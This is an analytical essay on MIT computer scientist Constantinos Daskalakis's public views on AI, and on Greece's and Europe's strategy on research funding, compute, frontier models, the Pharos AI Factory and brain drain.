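# Constantinos Daskalakis on Europe's Position in the Global AI Race

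## Who Daskalakis is and what he has said in public

Constantinos (Costis) Daskalakis is a Greek computer scientist and the Avanessians Professor of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2023 he became chair of the High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Committee), a group of experts that advised the Greek prime minister on a national AI strategy. Both positions give his opinion weight in Greece's debate over what the country and Europe can still achieve in AI.

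Some terms recur in that debate. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, mostly supplied by specialized chips in data centers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Basic research seeks new knowledge and methods rather than a particular product. Brain drain is the lasting emigration of highly trained people from a country.

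Daskalakis's career partly fits the definition of brain drain. He took his first degree at the National Technical University of Athens and his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the members' CVs that atlantea.news (2023) published, and then took a chair at MIT. He made his name by showing that finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player in a game can gain by changing only their own, is as hard as a whole class of problems for which researchers believe no fast general method exists. But part of his work is back in Greece, where he is chief scientist of Archimedes, an AI research center in Athens. That post gives him a professional interest in public funding for Greek AI research. He may still be right when he recommends such research, but his interest is a reason to look for support from people who don't share it.

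### The Committee

The office of Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis announced the Committee in October 2023. The regional news site e-ptolemeos.gr named Daskalakis as the Committee's head, and Greek Reporter published its stated purpose and biographies of all eleven members. The press office said the reason for acting was "the geometric progress of Artificial Intelligence." It asked the Committee to advise on how Greece could benefit from the technology and protect itself against the inequalities and dangers it might bring.

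The Committee's legal basis is a formal decision by the Prime Minister of Greece, *Σύσταση, συγκρότηση και λειτουργία Συμβουλευτικής Επιτροπής για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which covers its establishment, composition and operation. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* dates the founding to November 2023, a month after the announcement, probably because the Committee started work then.

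Five of the eleven members came from computing or data science: Daskalakis, Kimon Drakopoulos of the University of Southern California, Vangelis Karkaletsis of the Greek research center Demokritos, Ioannis Pittas of the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, and Timos Sellis, the director of Archimedes, the Athens research center where Daskalakis also held a senior post. The others were two philosophers (one of them John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI), a constitutional lawyer, a political economist then serving as Greece's ambassador to the OECD, a sociologist of the internet, and a venture investor, Andreas Stavropoulos.

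The Committee's brief included Europe, mainly as a place for Greece to argue its case. An entry in the OECD's online register of AI policies, *High Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists among the Committee's tasks looking for areas where Greece has a competitive advantage, reconciling ethical and regulatory rules with innovation, and drafting national positions for the European debate on AI regulation. The Committee was also to explore the prospects for using AI in Europe.

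Its main product was the November 2024 report *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which is organized around innovation, education and research, regulation, and the state's use of AI. The members presented their recommendations to Mitsotakis on November 25, according to Protothema's *Six flagship projects for Artificial Intelligence in Greece* (2024). According to the report's credits, Pittas served only from November 2023 to April 2024.

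Daskalakis no longer holds the chair, but when and why he stopped is unclear. The Blueprint's credits list him as chair in November 2024. On September 20, 2026, Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης*, an article on the Greek business site Sofokleousin, called him the former chair, so he stopped being chair sometime in those twenty-two months. The OECD register narrows this span only a little, if at all, because its July 2025 entry describes the Committee in the present tense, which suggests that it still existed then but does not show who led it. "Former" could equally mean that he resigned or that the committee delivered its report and gradually stopped meeting. Nothing in the public record indicates that he left over a quarrel with the government.

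### His statements by date

Daskalakis was talking to Greek audiences about the politics of AI well before the government asked for his advice. In April 2018, while visiting Greece to lecture at universities, he gave an interview to the Athens-Macedonian News Agency (AMNA), the country's public news agency, which the blog Hellenic Daily News reposted in English. His main worry was unequal access. He called on everyone able to understand the technology to protect access to its benefits, so that "'two-speed' countries, companies or citizens do not exist." He also thought that education, legislation and justice were too slow for the pace of change. His example was fake news, which had spread before legislators could act, and he expected a new problem to emerge by the time they had drafted a law against it. He saw the remedy more in a public able to defend itself than in better laws.

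He developed that thought a month later in a talk at a summit at the Stavros Niarchos Foundation Cultural Center in Athens. According to Greek Reporter, he said Greeks must become technologically literate and familiar with algorithms and AI. He urged them to think both globally and locally, and to overcome the country's economic and social dysfunctions. He was cautious about the technology itself, telling the audience that AI "is coming, but has not arrived yet" and that people should be "a bit more grounded" in what they expected of it.

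The benefits he described came mostly from markets: online auctions, ride services such as Uber, and platforms where people exchange information or meet. He attributed their success to how well they match supply and demand, an explanation that fits his work on computation and economics. He accordingly advised Greeks who wanted to found a company to find an idea that solves a problem, and to solve it efficiently. This was advice for a start-up in a small economy. The account of the talk contains nothing on whether Greece or Europe should build its own large AI models, a question few people were asking in 2018, four and a half years before ChatGPT was released.

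Daskalakis then described the risks of AI. He said it was often unreliable, and that a self-driving car could kill someone if it misidentified an image. He added that machines have trouble making ethical decisions by algorithm because ethical judgment is hard to write down as rules. People could manipulate algorithms for political ends or use them to produce fake news. Algorithms could reproduce racist or sexist stereotypes, and companies or governments could use personal data covertly. He wanted a general public discussion of these risks to begin immediately, "so we can influence our future and prevent it from becoming dystopic." He dismissed talk of a "war between humans and machines" and expected reality to be more complicated.

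The talk shows that, before anyone had asked him for a strategy, Daskalakis thought Greece needed citizens who understand the technology. He returned to this theme in January 2020, when he lectured at the Eugenides Foundation in Athens. Stamoulou (2020), in *MIT Professor Constantinos Daskalakis*, reported his view that a responsible citizen today needs to know how computers work. The Committee later listed preparing citizens for AI, with teaching from primary school onward, first among its priorities. The 2018 talk is much weaker evidence of what he thinks about the technology now. His remark that AI "has not arrived yet" was about the systems of that year, and it would be unfair to quote it as his current opinion.

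In July 2025, after the Blueprint of November 2024, Daskalakis had a conversation with Mitsotakis that was mostly about regulation. In June 2026 he appeared in a public discussion with Ilja Nothnagel, director general of the German-Hellenic Chamber of Industry and Commerce. Naftemporiki's *MIT's Daskalakis urges Greece to move beyond digitization and embrace AI* (2026) summarizes his message in its title, and iefimerida.gr's *Δασκαλάκης -ΜΙΤ* (2026) adds that he wanted Greece to do this through research and "smart" services. In September 2026 he gave AMNA another interview, this time on the dangers of AI.

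No statement has surfaced, in Greek or English, in which Daskalakis directly compares Europe with the United States and China. The closest is a passage about Greece alone in the Blueprint, which he co-wrote. The Blueprint calls Greece "a relative latecomer to the AI space" and says that other nations, which it does not name there, dominate the field in innovation, market share and the training of people. Any account of his views on Europe's position therefore has to infer them from what he has said about narrower subjects, and say so.

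### How much weight each kind of source can bear

A direct quotation is the best evidence of what Daskalakis thinks, if it comes with its date and context. Quotations in English articles may be translated from Greek, however. The claim he makes is still safe to rely on, but it is risky to read much into a single adjective that the translator may have chosen.

The 2018 talk also appears in Protothema's *Greek MIT professor says country must get ready for Artificial Intelligence*, with the same quotations in the same order. Protothema took the text from Greek Reporter, which credits AMNA, so the two outlets carry the same AMNA report. AMNA is also the source of the April 2018 and September 2026 interviews, which means much of what the Greek public has read of him came through one news agency.

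The Blueprint credits eleven people as authors and thirty more as contributors, and the consulting firm Accenture gave technical and operational support. As chair, Daskalakis put his name to the whole document, so it is fair to say that he publicly endorsed its recommendations, but not to credit him with any particular sentence. The introduction describes AI as at heart "a combination of optimization and statistics" that also draws on game theory, which sounds very much like him. The principle that nobody should treat AI as a way to replace human endeavor merely to cut costs could as easily have come from one of the philosophers, but both attributions are guesses. A view found only in the Blueprint belongs to Daskalakis and his colleagues together. Committee members also compromise, and may sign a text while preferring something stronger or weaker on a given point.

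In an interview or a public conversation, the premises of a question belong to the person who asks it. In April 2018, AMNA's interviewer asked Daskalakis whether human beings would suffer an existential shock, with their primacy on the planet in doubt for the first time. He replied that he hoped the opposite would happen, but a careless summary could say that he predicted the shock. His conversation with Mitsotakis requires the same care, because a head of government with policies to defend did part of the talking. *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ discussion with Andreas Stavropoulos* (2024), a transcript on the Greek prime minister's website, contains a harmless example in which Stavropoulos, who was asking the questions, and not Mitsotakis, says that Mitsotakis had set up the Committee about a year earlier.

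A journalist's paraphrase is weaker than any of these, and a headline is weaker still, because an editor often writes it to fit a space. Coverage from September 20, 2026 shows how much the two can differ. Ζαφειροπούλου reported Daskalakis as telling AMNA that a complete loss of control over AI remains hypothetical, while unpredictable or unwanted behavior is a real danger inherent in how large neural networks work. The same day, HuffPost Greece published *Δασκαλάκης (ΜΙΤ): Ο κίνδυνος να χάσει ο άνθρωπος τον έλεγχο* (Zachioti, 2026), whose headline attributes nearly the opposite view to him, that the danger of humans losing control of AI is real, not hypothetical.

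These cannot both be accurate unless the two writers meant different things by "control." The narrower version looks more likely. The headline of iefimerida.gr's *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης* (2026) describes unpredictable or unwanted behavior as the danger that is already real, and Skai.gr's *Δασκαλάκης* (2026) also focuses on unpredictable AI. These outlets may all have worked from the same interview, so their agreement is evidence of how editors read it, not independent confirmation. The narrower version also fits his views in 2018, when he worried about unreliable systems and dismissed talk of a war against the machines, though he may have changed his mind since. The HuffPost headline alone is not enough to show that he regards a complete loss of human control as a present danger.

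## Competing on model size or on basic research

According to Euro2day's *Daskalakis*, he said in June 2026 that the challenge for academics is to produce the basic research that feeds innovation, not to compete with large technology companies on the scale of their models. This is the closest he has come to giving advice on competing with those companies. He was speaking with Yannis Pantazopoulos, editor-in-chief of the Greek media outlet LiFO, at The Upfront Initiative, an event at the Athens Conservatory that LiFO co-organizes. Scale here means mainly the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training, along with the amount of data and compute used in training.

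The English text of that article is a machine translation of a reporter's paraphrase, so his exact words may have differed. He also wanted everyone to have access to AI, to avoid a "two-speed" society and economy, a worry he had voiced in 2018. This time he added that the outcome depends on policy and on strategic investment by governments and businesses. He expected significant discoveries about the natural world over the next decade if researchers had investment, access and strategic direction.

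Daskalakis doesn't mention Europe in any of these remarks, so it is a fairly bold inference that he wants Europe to leave large models to the Americans and spend its money on research. Europe has companies as well as universities, and he called on businesses to invest too. He could consistently think that a European company should race against OpenAI even though no university should.

### What the argument needs

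Daskalakis did not explain the remark, but it is good advice for a government only if universities cannot match the companies' compute, basic research leads to practical advances, and the country that pays for the research keeps enough of the gain to justify the cost.

Few people would dispute the premise about compute. The American companies Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta intend to spend $650 billion on data centers in 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure in DW's *AI* (2026). That is more than 150 times what Greece spends on research, which Euro2day's *Έρευνα και καινοτομία* (2026) puts at €3.66 billion, and no plausible increase in university funding would close the gap.

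But universities that give up on building frontier models may still need to use them. Alex Petropoulos is chief of staff at the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank that works to prepare Europe for advanced AI. He told Velidakis (2026), in WIRED Greece's *Άλεξ Πετρόπουλος*, that doing the best science in the world requires access to the world's best models. Daskalakis asked for access as well as investment, which suggests that he sees this problem, though the report of his remarks does not explain what kind of access he meant.

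Daskalakis had defended the usefulness of research two years earlier, at the Delphi Economic Forum in April 2024. Infocom (2024) quoted him, in Greek, as saying that the tools for drawing conclusions from data come from a great deal of university research. He also called investment by companies very important. He seems to see universities as supplying methods and companies as turning them into products.

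Some historical evidence supports this view. DW notes that DARPA, the US agency that develops technologies for military use, played an important role in the development of the internet and GPS. But these are famous successes, and a fair test would also count the programs that produced nothing. DARPA also funds research with military uses in mind, so its record is better evidence for patient public funding than for basic research done without a practical aim.

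The premise about who keeps the gain is the hardest to defend. Researchers publish their results, and a company in California can read a paper from Athens the day it appears. Researchers also move, as Daskalakis did. Europe's record is discouraging. According to DW, Europe does excellent research but has struggled to turn start-ups into large companies or to attract as much venture capital as the United States. Greece files only 10.3 patent applications per million inhabitants, according to Euro2day. Patents are a crude measure for AI because researchers often give away their methods in papers and code, but this openness also makes it harder for a country to keep the gain.

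A small country that stopped funding research to save money would struggle to use other people's papers, because reading them usefully takes people who could have written them. With no active researchers, it would be slow to notice which new methods matter and would have nobody to adapt them for a local hospital or shipping company. Its best students would also have another reason to leave.

A country can profit from basic research without keeping most of the gain. In a hypothetical case where a research program costs €1 billion and eventually creates €10 billion of value worldwide, a country that keeps 5 percent of the value gets back €500 million and loses half its money, while a union of countries that keeps 20 percent gets back €2 billion and doubles its money. A researcher who moves from Athens to Paris also leaves Greece but stays in the European Union. The case for basic research is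 therefore stronger for Europe as a whole than for Greece alone, and stronger still if the EU funds it. Daskalakis has argued mainly for Greek investment, most recently in June 2026, when Naftemporiki reported his call for a research community able to produce globally competitive knowledge.

### The size of Europe's gap

Petropoulos estimated in an interview with Velidakis that Europe has 5 percent of the world's computing power for AI and the United States has 80 percent. These figures could refer to where the computing power is located or to who owns it. An American company's data center in Europe counts as European by location but American by ownership, which matters in a dispute over who may use the machines.

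The $650 billion is one year's planned spending by four companies with headquarters in the United States. It includes what they build anywhere in the world and leaves out every other investor. It gives an idea of how fast the leaders are adding capacity, but not of how much Europe already has.

*The Technological Paradigm, Stupid*, a paper from Bocconi University's Institute for European Policymaking, puts European public spending on "digital" at about €4 billion a year and US public spending at just above $3 billion. The American figure comes from the 2024 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, so it is now dated. "Digital" may also cover more than AI, which would make Europe's spending look higher by comparison. Even so, the governments were spending sums of the same order, and the paper locates the gap in private investment.

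That finding makes it harder to turn Daskalakis's remark into a European strategy. If Europe already does good research but lacks private capital, more money for basic research would add to a strength without easing the shortage. *The EU's AI strategy*, a paper from the Greek foreign-policy think tank ELIAMEP, finds the EU far behind the United States and China on almost all key measures. It attributes the gap to barriers within the single market and a lack of venture capital, neither of which more research would remove.

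The economist Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on innovation and growth, thinks Europe needs both. He told DW that the first step is a better research environment with more long-term funding, and then called for more venture capital and more pension funds. He also proposed a French-German version of DARPA that other countries could join, because he doubts that all EU members would support a European one. Like Daskalakis, Aghion is an academic and may favor research budgets, but he has no post at a Greek AI center. Daskalakis's view needs this kind of outside support, though Aghion backs research as one part of a larger program.

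Europe has the savings to pay for that program. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said in May 2026 that European households hold about €12 trillion, but most of it goes into real estate and government bonds. The EU has tried for many years to integrate its capital markets, without much success. Marlene Schörner of the Jacques Delors Center in Berlin told DW that investors hesitate partly because bankruptcy laws differ widely between member states, and they want to know whether they can recover their money when a company fails.

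### Build, adopt or host

Prime Minister Mitsotakis wants Europe to build its own AI models, as he said in a November 2025 public discussion with Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. Ta Nea's *Mitsotakis says Europe can build its own powerful AI models* (2025) reports that he did not want Europe to rely solely on the United States for the underlying technology. He called for "sovereign AI systems" that respect Europe's cultural heritage, its many languages and its commitment to transparency. The article includes none of Mensch's replies, so this position is Mitsotakis's alone. His argument is mostly about control and culture. A model could meet those aims without being the best in the world or earning much money, and Mitsotakis did not explain who would pay for one that could compete with the best.

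*The smart second mover*, an essay Saa-Requejo co-wrote for the blog Silicon Continent, argues that the attempt is a costly mistake because nobody yet knows who will profit from AI. The money may go to chipmakers or to companies that use AI, and a bet on building models covers only one possibility. Energy also costs two to three times as much in Europe as in America, and European planning rules make construction very difficult. The essay therefore recommends that Europe apply AI on a large scale, as Germany and the United States did with British technology in the nineteenth century.

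Saa-Requejo concedes that buying models from abroad is risky. European telephone companies became "dumb pipes" for American services, and European hotels pay a single booking platform fees of up to 30 percent. The essay's remedy is to force suppliers to compete. Companies that sell models in Europe would have to offer standard interfaces, let customers take their data elsewhere and give up exclusive contracts. European industries would pool production data and anonymized health records, which foreign suppliers could not easily copy. Tax breaks would reward firms that build AI into their work. The essay cites Spotify and SAP as proof that a European company can grow very large on platforms it does not own.

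This is close to something Daskalakis said at The Upfront Initiative. When asked how AI will change work and productivity, he said he expected the winners to include large companies that manage to integrate the technology into their processes, and companies that understand people and their customers' needs, Euro2day reported. He did not mention companies that build models. But he was discussing the workplace, not European strategy, so this is at most a hint that he would accept the second-mover approach. Aghion comes closer to endorsing that approach. He wants Europe to apply AI in fields where Europe is already strong, above all in health, where he considers its data much better than America's.

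Petropoulos wants Europe to build data centers quickly. He calls Europe's present position "embarrassingly weak" and thinks a European government's chance to create a frontier company has passed. He told Velidakis that trying to build a European frontier model would still be sensible, but that American companies respond to each new model by training a larger one. He would put 10 percent of the effort there and the rest elsewhere. He expects data centers to stay scarce for at least five years, so if Europe had 20 percent of the world's capacity, it could answer an American threat to cut off its models by threatening to shut that capacity down.

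Going from 5 to 20 percent would take more than a fourfold increase, because the total is growing. If world capacity doubled, Europe would need eight times its present capacity and would have to build 35 percent of everything new. If world capacity grew tenfold, Europe would need forty times its present capacity and about 22 percent of the new construction. It would have to do this with the energy prices and planning rules that *The smart second mover* describes. The threat also works only if European governments could switch the machines off, and American owners would fight that in court and in Washington. Petropoulos himself does not regard compute as a permanent answer.

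Petropoulos and Saa-Requejo both think that Europe has lost the race to the frontier for now, and Aghion thinks that catching up in large language models may be impossible. Petropoulos and Saa-Requejo disagree about whether the best models will remain available to buy. *The smart second mover* treats AI as close to a commodity, citing collapsing prices and several similar suppliers. Petropoulos expects shortages in which American companies serve their own market first, and he thinks limited compute and American interests would be enough to cause this, without any hostility. If he is right, Europe could adopt AI very well and then lose its supply, whereas Saa-Requejo's view implies that Europe could spend a fortune on bargaining power over a product that anyone can buy cheaply.

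Daskalakis and Petropoulos also have different timescales in mind. Daskalakis was talking about discoveries a decade away. Petropoulos, who helped write *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe depends on the United States for the strongest models and the compute behind them, thinks those models may become critical for defense, cybersecurity and science within the next five years. If a country loses access to them in three years, basic research that pays off in ten does little to help. Such research complements the other strategies more than it competes with them, and it depends on at least one of them working in the meantime.

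### Mistral Large 4

In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, the technology site The Next Web reported. Weights are the values of the parameters after training, and anyone with enough hardware can download them and run the model without asking Mistral. The release shows that a European company can train a model of that size, which supports Mitsotakis's side of the debate.

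Large 4's size does not show that Europe has caught up, because the number of parameters is a poor measure of what a model can do. It is a poor measure even of the compute behind a model, since many large models use only some of their parameters at each step. To refute Petropoulos, Mistral would have to match the best American models on the same tasks with Large 4, and then again with its next model. Even if Large 4 falls short of the frontier, it meets much of the need for control, because no foreign government can easily withdraw a model that Europeans have already copied.

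The release also suits the second-mover strategy, since a downloadable model gives European firms an alternative when a supplier raises its prices. ELIAMEP similarly recommends that Europe focus on leading in open-source AI, to encourage businesses to adopt the technology. But running a trillion-parameter model for millions of people still takes many specialized chips, so Large 4 does not weaken Petropoulos's case for data centers.

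Universities benefit more directly. Researchers who have a model's weights can inspect the model, alter it and measure what changes, which they cannot do if they can reach it only through a company's website. A lab in Athens could do basic research on a very large model without paying to train one, as long as somebody paid for the machines to run it.

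## Talent and specialization in Greece

Daskalakis thinks Greece has highly skilled talent and a solid scientific foundation, but needs targeted policies and substantial investment to build a research community on them. He gave this view in June 2026 at an event that the German-Hellenic Chamber of Industry and Commerce held after its annual general assembly, according to Naftemporiki, which paraphrased his remarks rather than quoting them.

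Daskalakis said Greece has made real progress in digitization, above all in how citizens deal with public offices. He advised the state to develop "smart" services next, in which agencies use data and AI to coordinate with each other and respond faster. For example, a smart service might transfer a certificate between agencies, so that a citizen doesn't have to download it from one and upload it to the other, as a service that is only digitized might require.

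Daskalakis named robotics and biotechnology as areas for cooperation with Germany because he expects both to play a leading role in the future. German industry is an obvious customer for robots, but the article does not explain what Greece would contribute. He also said that AI can transfer knowledge from fields with plenty of data to fields with little, a point that matters more for a small country. Greece will always have fewer patients and fewer pages of text than Germany, so it gains a lot if a model trained mostly on foreign data needs only a little Greek data to adapt.

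Daskalakis has said that Greece must invest "a significant share of GDP" to get onto the AI map and that "incremental interventions alone will not achieve this," according to Naftemporiki's *Daedalus supercomputer to be operational in the fall*, published before the summer of 2026. The quotation includes no figure. Carassava reports in *Greece Pivots to AI Economy with €150M Investment Push, Minister Says* that the government set aside €150 million for AI in its 2026 investment budget. That is about 0.06 percent of Greek GDP, which is roughly €250 billion. Spending half a percent would take more than eight times as much.

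### The six flagship projects

The Committee had already proposed where such money could go. In the Blueprint of November 2024, Daskalakis and colleagues recommended six flagship projects:

1. Make Greece a model in collecting and governing data, with new government units to catalog public data and coordinate AI strategy.
2. Establish a world-class institute for AI research and education.
3. Build a central online platform for AI education, which would also host competitions.
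4. Foster AI ecosystems around data, compute, investment, training and mentoring.
5. Create a data space for the Greek language and Greek culture.
6. Launch a global forum on AI ethics and an observatory for the democratic process.

The descriptions of these projects contain no costs, so a minister could not tell from them which to fund first.

The government has started on the data project. The Ministry of Digital Governance now has a Special Secretariat for Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance, whose name appears at the top of the ministry's reply to a member of parliament, *Απάντηση επί της υπ' αρ. 2475-27.5.2026 Ερώτησης* (2026). The minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, said the state had recently put 22,000 high-quality datasets online, according to Euro2day's *Papastergiou* (2026), but that number doesn't show whether anyone needs them. The plan itself also contains a tension, because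 the Committee argues that proprietary data gives a country an edge but recommends opening much of it. The Blueprint partly addresses this by proposing to make access to some datasets conditional on research investment in Greece.

### A new research institute

The second project is the AI Center of Excellence, a new graduate school and research center. The Committee wants it to train Greek and foreign students, advise the government, run courses for executives and help schools teach AI, possibly in partnership with a foreign university. Greece is supposed to have two advantages here: its many scientists in relevant fields, especially those abroad, and its historical relationship with the humanities and ethics. The scientists are a real advantage if enough of them would come. The historical relationship is a much weaker one, because people can study Greek philosophy anywhere, and a student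 who wants to study AI ethics will choose a university for its current teachers.

The Blueprint calls for "a substantial endowment" without naming a sum. If Greece put the whole €150 million from its 2026 budget into an endowment that paid out 4 percent a year, the Center would have €6 million a year, enough for about sixty researchers at €100,000 each, with nothing left for buildings or computers. A center that spent €40 million a year would need an endowment of €1 billion, or steady support from the state, the EU, companies and donors. The Committee hopes all of them will contribute.

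The government's progress on the Center is unclear. Daskalakis was still asking for investment in a research community nineteen months after the Blueprint appeared, which suggests that the Center had not yet made much difference. Carassava reports that Prime Minister Mitsotakis plans a separate ministry for higher education, research and innovation. Such a ministry could sponsor the Center, but creating it would not in itself fund any research.

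Archimedes, a unit of Greece's Athena Research Center, already does part of this job. The Committee wants the new Center to attract the best people from existing universities and research centers, so Archimedes could become its core or lose staff to it. In the Blueprint, the Committee also says that Greek universities and research centers are too fragmented and should consolidate their AI programs. Adding another institution fits poorly with that goal unless it absorbs some of the existing ones.

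Daskalakis, Sellis and Karkaletsis all helped write the Blueprint, and all have a stake in research funding. Daskalakis is chief scientist of Archimedes, Sellis directs it, and Karkaletsis directs an institute at Demokritos. People who run AI research in Greece have therefore advised Greece to spend more on it. They know the field better than most officials, but they are likely to notice a shortage of research money before a shortage of customers.

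Giorgos Verdi, a policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations, wrote ELIAMEP's paper on the EU's AI strategy, published in March 2026. He agrees with the Committee that Greece produces world-class AI researchers who often work abroad, but he is much less supportive of its proposal for the Center. He wants Greece to use its talent to build products for export, and he puts more emphasis on venture capital than on new institutes.

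### Pharos and Daedalus

The ecosystem project has progressed furthest. The Committee urged Greece to compete for an AI Factory, an EU hub that gives start-ups, researchers and smaller companies access to a publicly funded supercomputer, data and advice. It counted on Greece's growing supply of renewable electricity, a supercomputer already in preparation and the many AI start-ups whose Greek founders want a reason to expand in Greece. It also wanted the hub to subsidize computing for many applicants instead of giving a few free access after long vetting.

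EuroHPC, the EU body that co-funds supercomputers, chose the Greek proposal, Pharos, as one of its first seven AI Factories. The Committee deserves only some of the credit for Pharos, which thetimes.gr describes as part of the Committee's flagship projects. In March 2024, eight months before the Blueprint, EELLAK (2024), a Greek organization for open technologies, published a presentation that included a budget and a timetable for Daedalus, the supercomputer behind Pharos.

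According to that timetable, Daedalus would start operating in the last quarter of 2025. The OECD's *AI Factory*, an entry in its policy register, gives early 2026, and To Vima's *Greece launches PHAROS AI Factory to boost innovation* gives May 2026. Protothema reported that in March 2026 engineers were still assembling and testing the machine in the Czech Republic, with installation due that summer and Pharos to follow in the fall. It is unclear whether Daedalus was installed on schedule. A delay of about a year is ordinary for a public supercomputer but a serious disadvantage in AI, because the chips become outdated in the meantime. Daedalus uses more than 2,000 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, a generation Nvidia has since replaced.

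The published costs are not fully consistent. The OECD gives €58.9 million as the budget of Daedalus, while Naftemporiki gives the same sum as the budget of the whole AI Factory. Verdi puts the budget of Pharos at €30 million over 36 months. Most likely, the €58.9 million pays for the machine and the €30 million for the services around it. The total would then be about €89 million, which is large for Greek research but very small for AI.

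Daedalus should reach 89 petaflops, or 89 million billion calculations per second. Jupiter, the German supercomputer in the same European program, has about eleven times that capacity. The EU wants each of its planned AI "gigafactories" to hold 100,000 advanced chips, about fifty times as many as Daedalus. Daedalus is too small to train a model that rivals the best American ones, but Greek researchers could use it to adapt existing models, train small ones and run experiments. These uses fit Daskalakis's advice that academics should not compete on scale.

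### The Greek language and culture data space

The Committee sees Greece as having close to a monopoly in the fifth project, because no other country has as much Greek text or as strong a reason to collect it. The Blueprint describes commercial models such as ChatGPT as significantly worse in Greek than in English, and as reflecting mostly foreign knowledge and norms. The Committee therefore proposed an institution to gather high-quality Greek material, settle who owns the rights and license the data to developers, who could adapt existing models or train new ones. This description of the models dates from 2024, and the gap may have narrowed since.

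Pharos has taken over part of this work. Language and culture are among its priorities, and it plans to develop its own large language models, according to Naftemporiki. But a language model is only one possible use of a data space. Persuading publishers, broadcasters, museums and libraries to hand over material on terms acceptable to them and the developers is slower work, and it is unclear how much of this Greece has done. The Blueprint includes no cost for this project either.

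The project makes more sense as cultural policy than as industrial policy. If Greece licenses its data widely, foreign companies will make better Greek models, and Greeks will benefit from them whoever earns the profit. If it keeps the data for Greek firms, those firms will gain a head start in a small market, while most Greeks will go on using foreign models with less information about Greece. The first option seems better to me, but a government that chose it could no longer count on the project for exports.

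### Researchers who leave

The Blueprint refers to a "substantial brain drain" of graduates, most of whom leave after their first degree to study or work abroad. Its chapters on innovation and education do not say how many leave. The Blueprint instead reports that 11 percent of the European researchers whose work was chosen for oral presentation at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 were of Greek origin. Verdi also gives a figure of 11 percent, but for the share of papers chosen for oral presentation in 2023 that had a Greek co-author. Because the two figures measure different things in different years, they do not show that the Greek share held steady.

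Neither figure measures brain drain, because a Greek professor in Boston counts as much as one in Athens. The samples are also small. In 2019, the organizers chose only about 0.5 percent of submissions, a few dozen papers, for oral presentation. To measure the loss, the government would need to track where each year's graduates work five years later and how many come back.

The Committee's survey of start-ups is slightly more useful. It covered 21 AI companies based in Greece or with Greek founders, and skilled talent came out as the most important of the factors surveyed. Large Greek companies gave the same answer in interviews. But employers nearly always want more skilled people at the wages they already pay, and the survey did not test whether higher pay would have solved their problem.

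Many of the Committee's remedies are practical and cheap. It wants a faster Tech Visa for experts from outside the EU. Greece already offers tax breaks to professionals who move there, but the Blueprint calls the application process too bureaucratic and its outcome uncertain, so people give the benefit less weight. An online calculator and advisers who can pre-approve applicants would help. The Committee also wants to adapt military service for highly skilled people, because conscription discourages some Greek men who studied abroad from returning. It proposes scholarships that universities and companies would fund together, with incentives for graduates to stay.

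These measures would mostly help people who already want to live in Greece. They don't give a researcher who falls out with one employer another place to work there. The European Commission's *Greece's 2026 Digital Decade Country Report* (2026) finds that few Greek businesses adopt digital technology and that ICT specialists make up a small share of the workforce. Verdi counts 188 Greek AI start-ups, most at an early stage of funding. Tesla, Samsung and Meta have research sites in Greece, but the Committee describes them as small. With so few jobs in Greece, graduates of a doctoral program there may leave for cities such as London.

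A good doctoral program in Athens can benefit Greece even if most of its graduates emigrate. If most students now leave after their first degree, the program keeps them for perhaps four more years, and Greece gets the research they do in that time. Suppose that 100 students enroll who would otherwise have emigrated, and that 70 of them leave after their doctorates. Greece has still gained 30 researchers and about 400 years of work. The program fails only if it costs more than these gains are worth, or if the students would have stayed anyway.

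Emigrants can also help Greece from abroad. In July 2025 Daskalakis interviewed Mitsotakis at Greeks in AI, a conference for Greek researchers at home and abroad, as Protothema's *Mitsotakis* (2025) reported. A year later three people connected with the conference, Evangelos Kanoulas, Maria Vakalopoulou and Manos Koukoumidis, talked to Athens Voice about "brain circulation," the idea that people who work abroad can still bring knowledge, contacts and money home (*Οι Έλληνες της ΑΙ που έφυγαν, αλλά δεν εγκατέλειψαν την Ελλάδα*, "The Greeks of AI who left but did not abandon Greece," 2026).

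Daskalakis, with a chair at MIT and a post at Archimedes, is the best-known example of this. Students at Archimedes can learn from him without moving to Massachusetts. But few people can hold two such posts, and most of the others come to Greece only for a few days at a conference. It is even harder for two countries to share a company. Euronews' *Grecia in prima linea nell'AI* (2026) celebrated Greek AI talent worth billions and named Reflection and Runway, both American companies. Greece can be proud of their Greek founders, but most of the jobs and taxes are in the United States. The better test of a network such as Greeks in AI is how many joint doctorates, research sites and investments in Greece it produces.

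### How many specialties a small country can afford

Verdi thinks the Committee avoided the hardest choice. He argues that AI takes so many resources that a small country can improve its position only by dominating a specialized field, and that Greece should concentrate on "one or two." He suggests agriculture and climate resilience. Greek developers could collect data on Greek farms and sell their models abroad. Systems that predict fires, heatwaves and droughts would find customers in southern Europe, California and Australia. He faults the Blueprint for not defining and pursuing such niches in the private sector.

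He is partly right. The introduction to the Blueprint alone names culture, shipping, tourism, agriculture, energy, climate and defense, and the chapters on innovation and education together contain 31 numbered proposals. But the Committee also criticized Greece's existing innovation hubs for trying to cover everything, and recommended that the AI Factory begin with two or three areas from a list of six. That is close to Verdi's "one or two", though Verdi names his choices and the Committee left the decision to others.

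Pharos has since settled on three broad fields: health, Greek language and culture, and sustainability. Health alone could absorb its entire budget. Verdi chose climate resilience and agriculture, and he wants Greek projects in both to have priority access to the computer. Climate resilience fits under sustainability, but agriculture is not a Pharos priority in its own right. Daskalakis's suggestions for cooperation with Germany add biotechnology, which is on the Committee's list of six, and robotics, which is not. Greece will have to turn down some good ideas if it wants to specialize, and so far its advisers have been better at adding ideas than at rejecting them.

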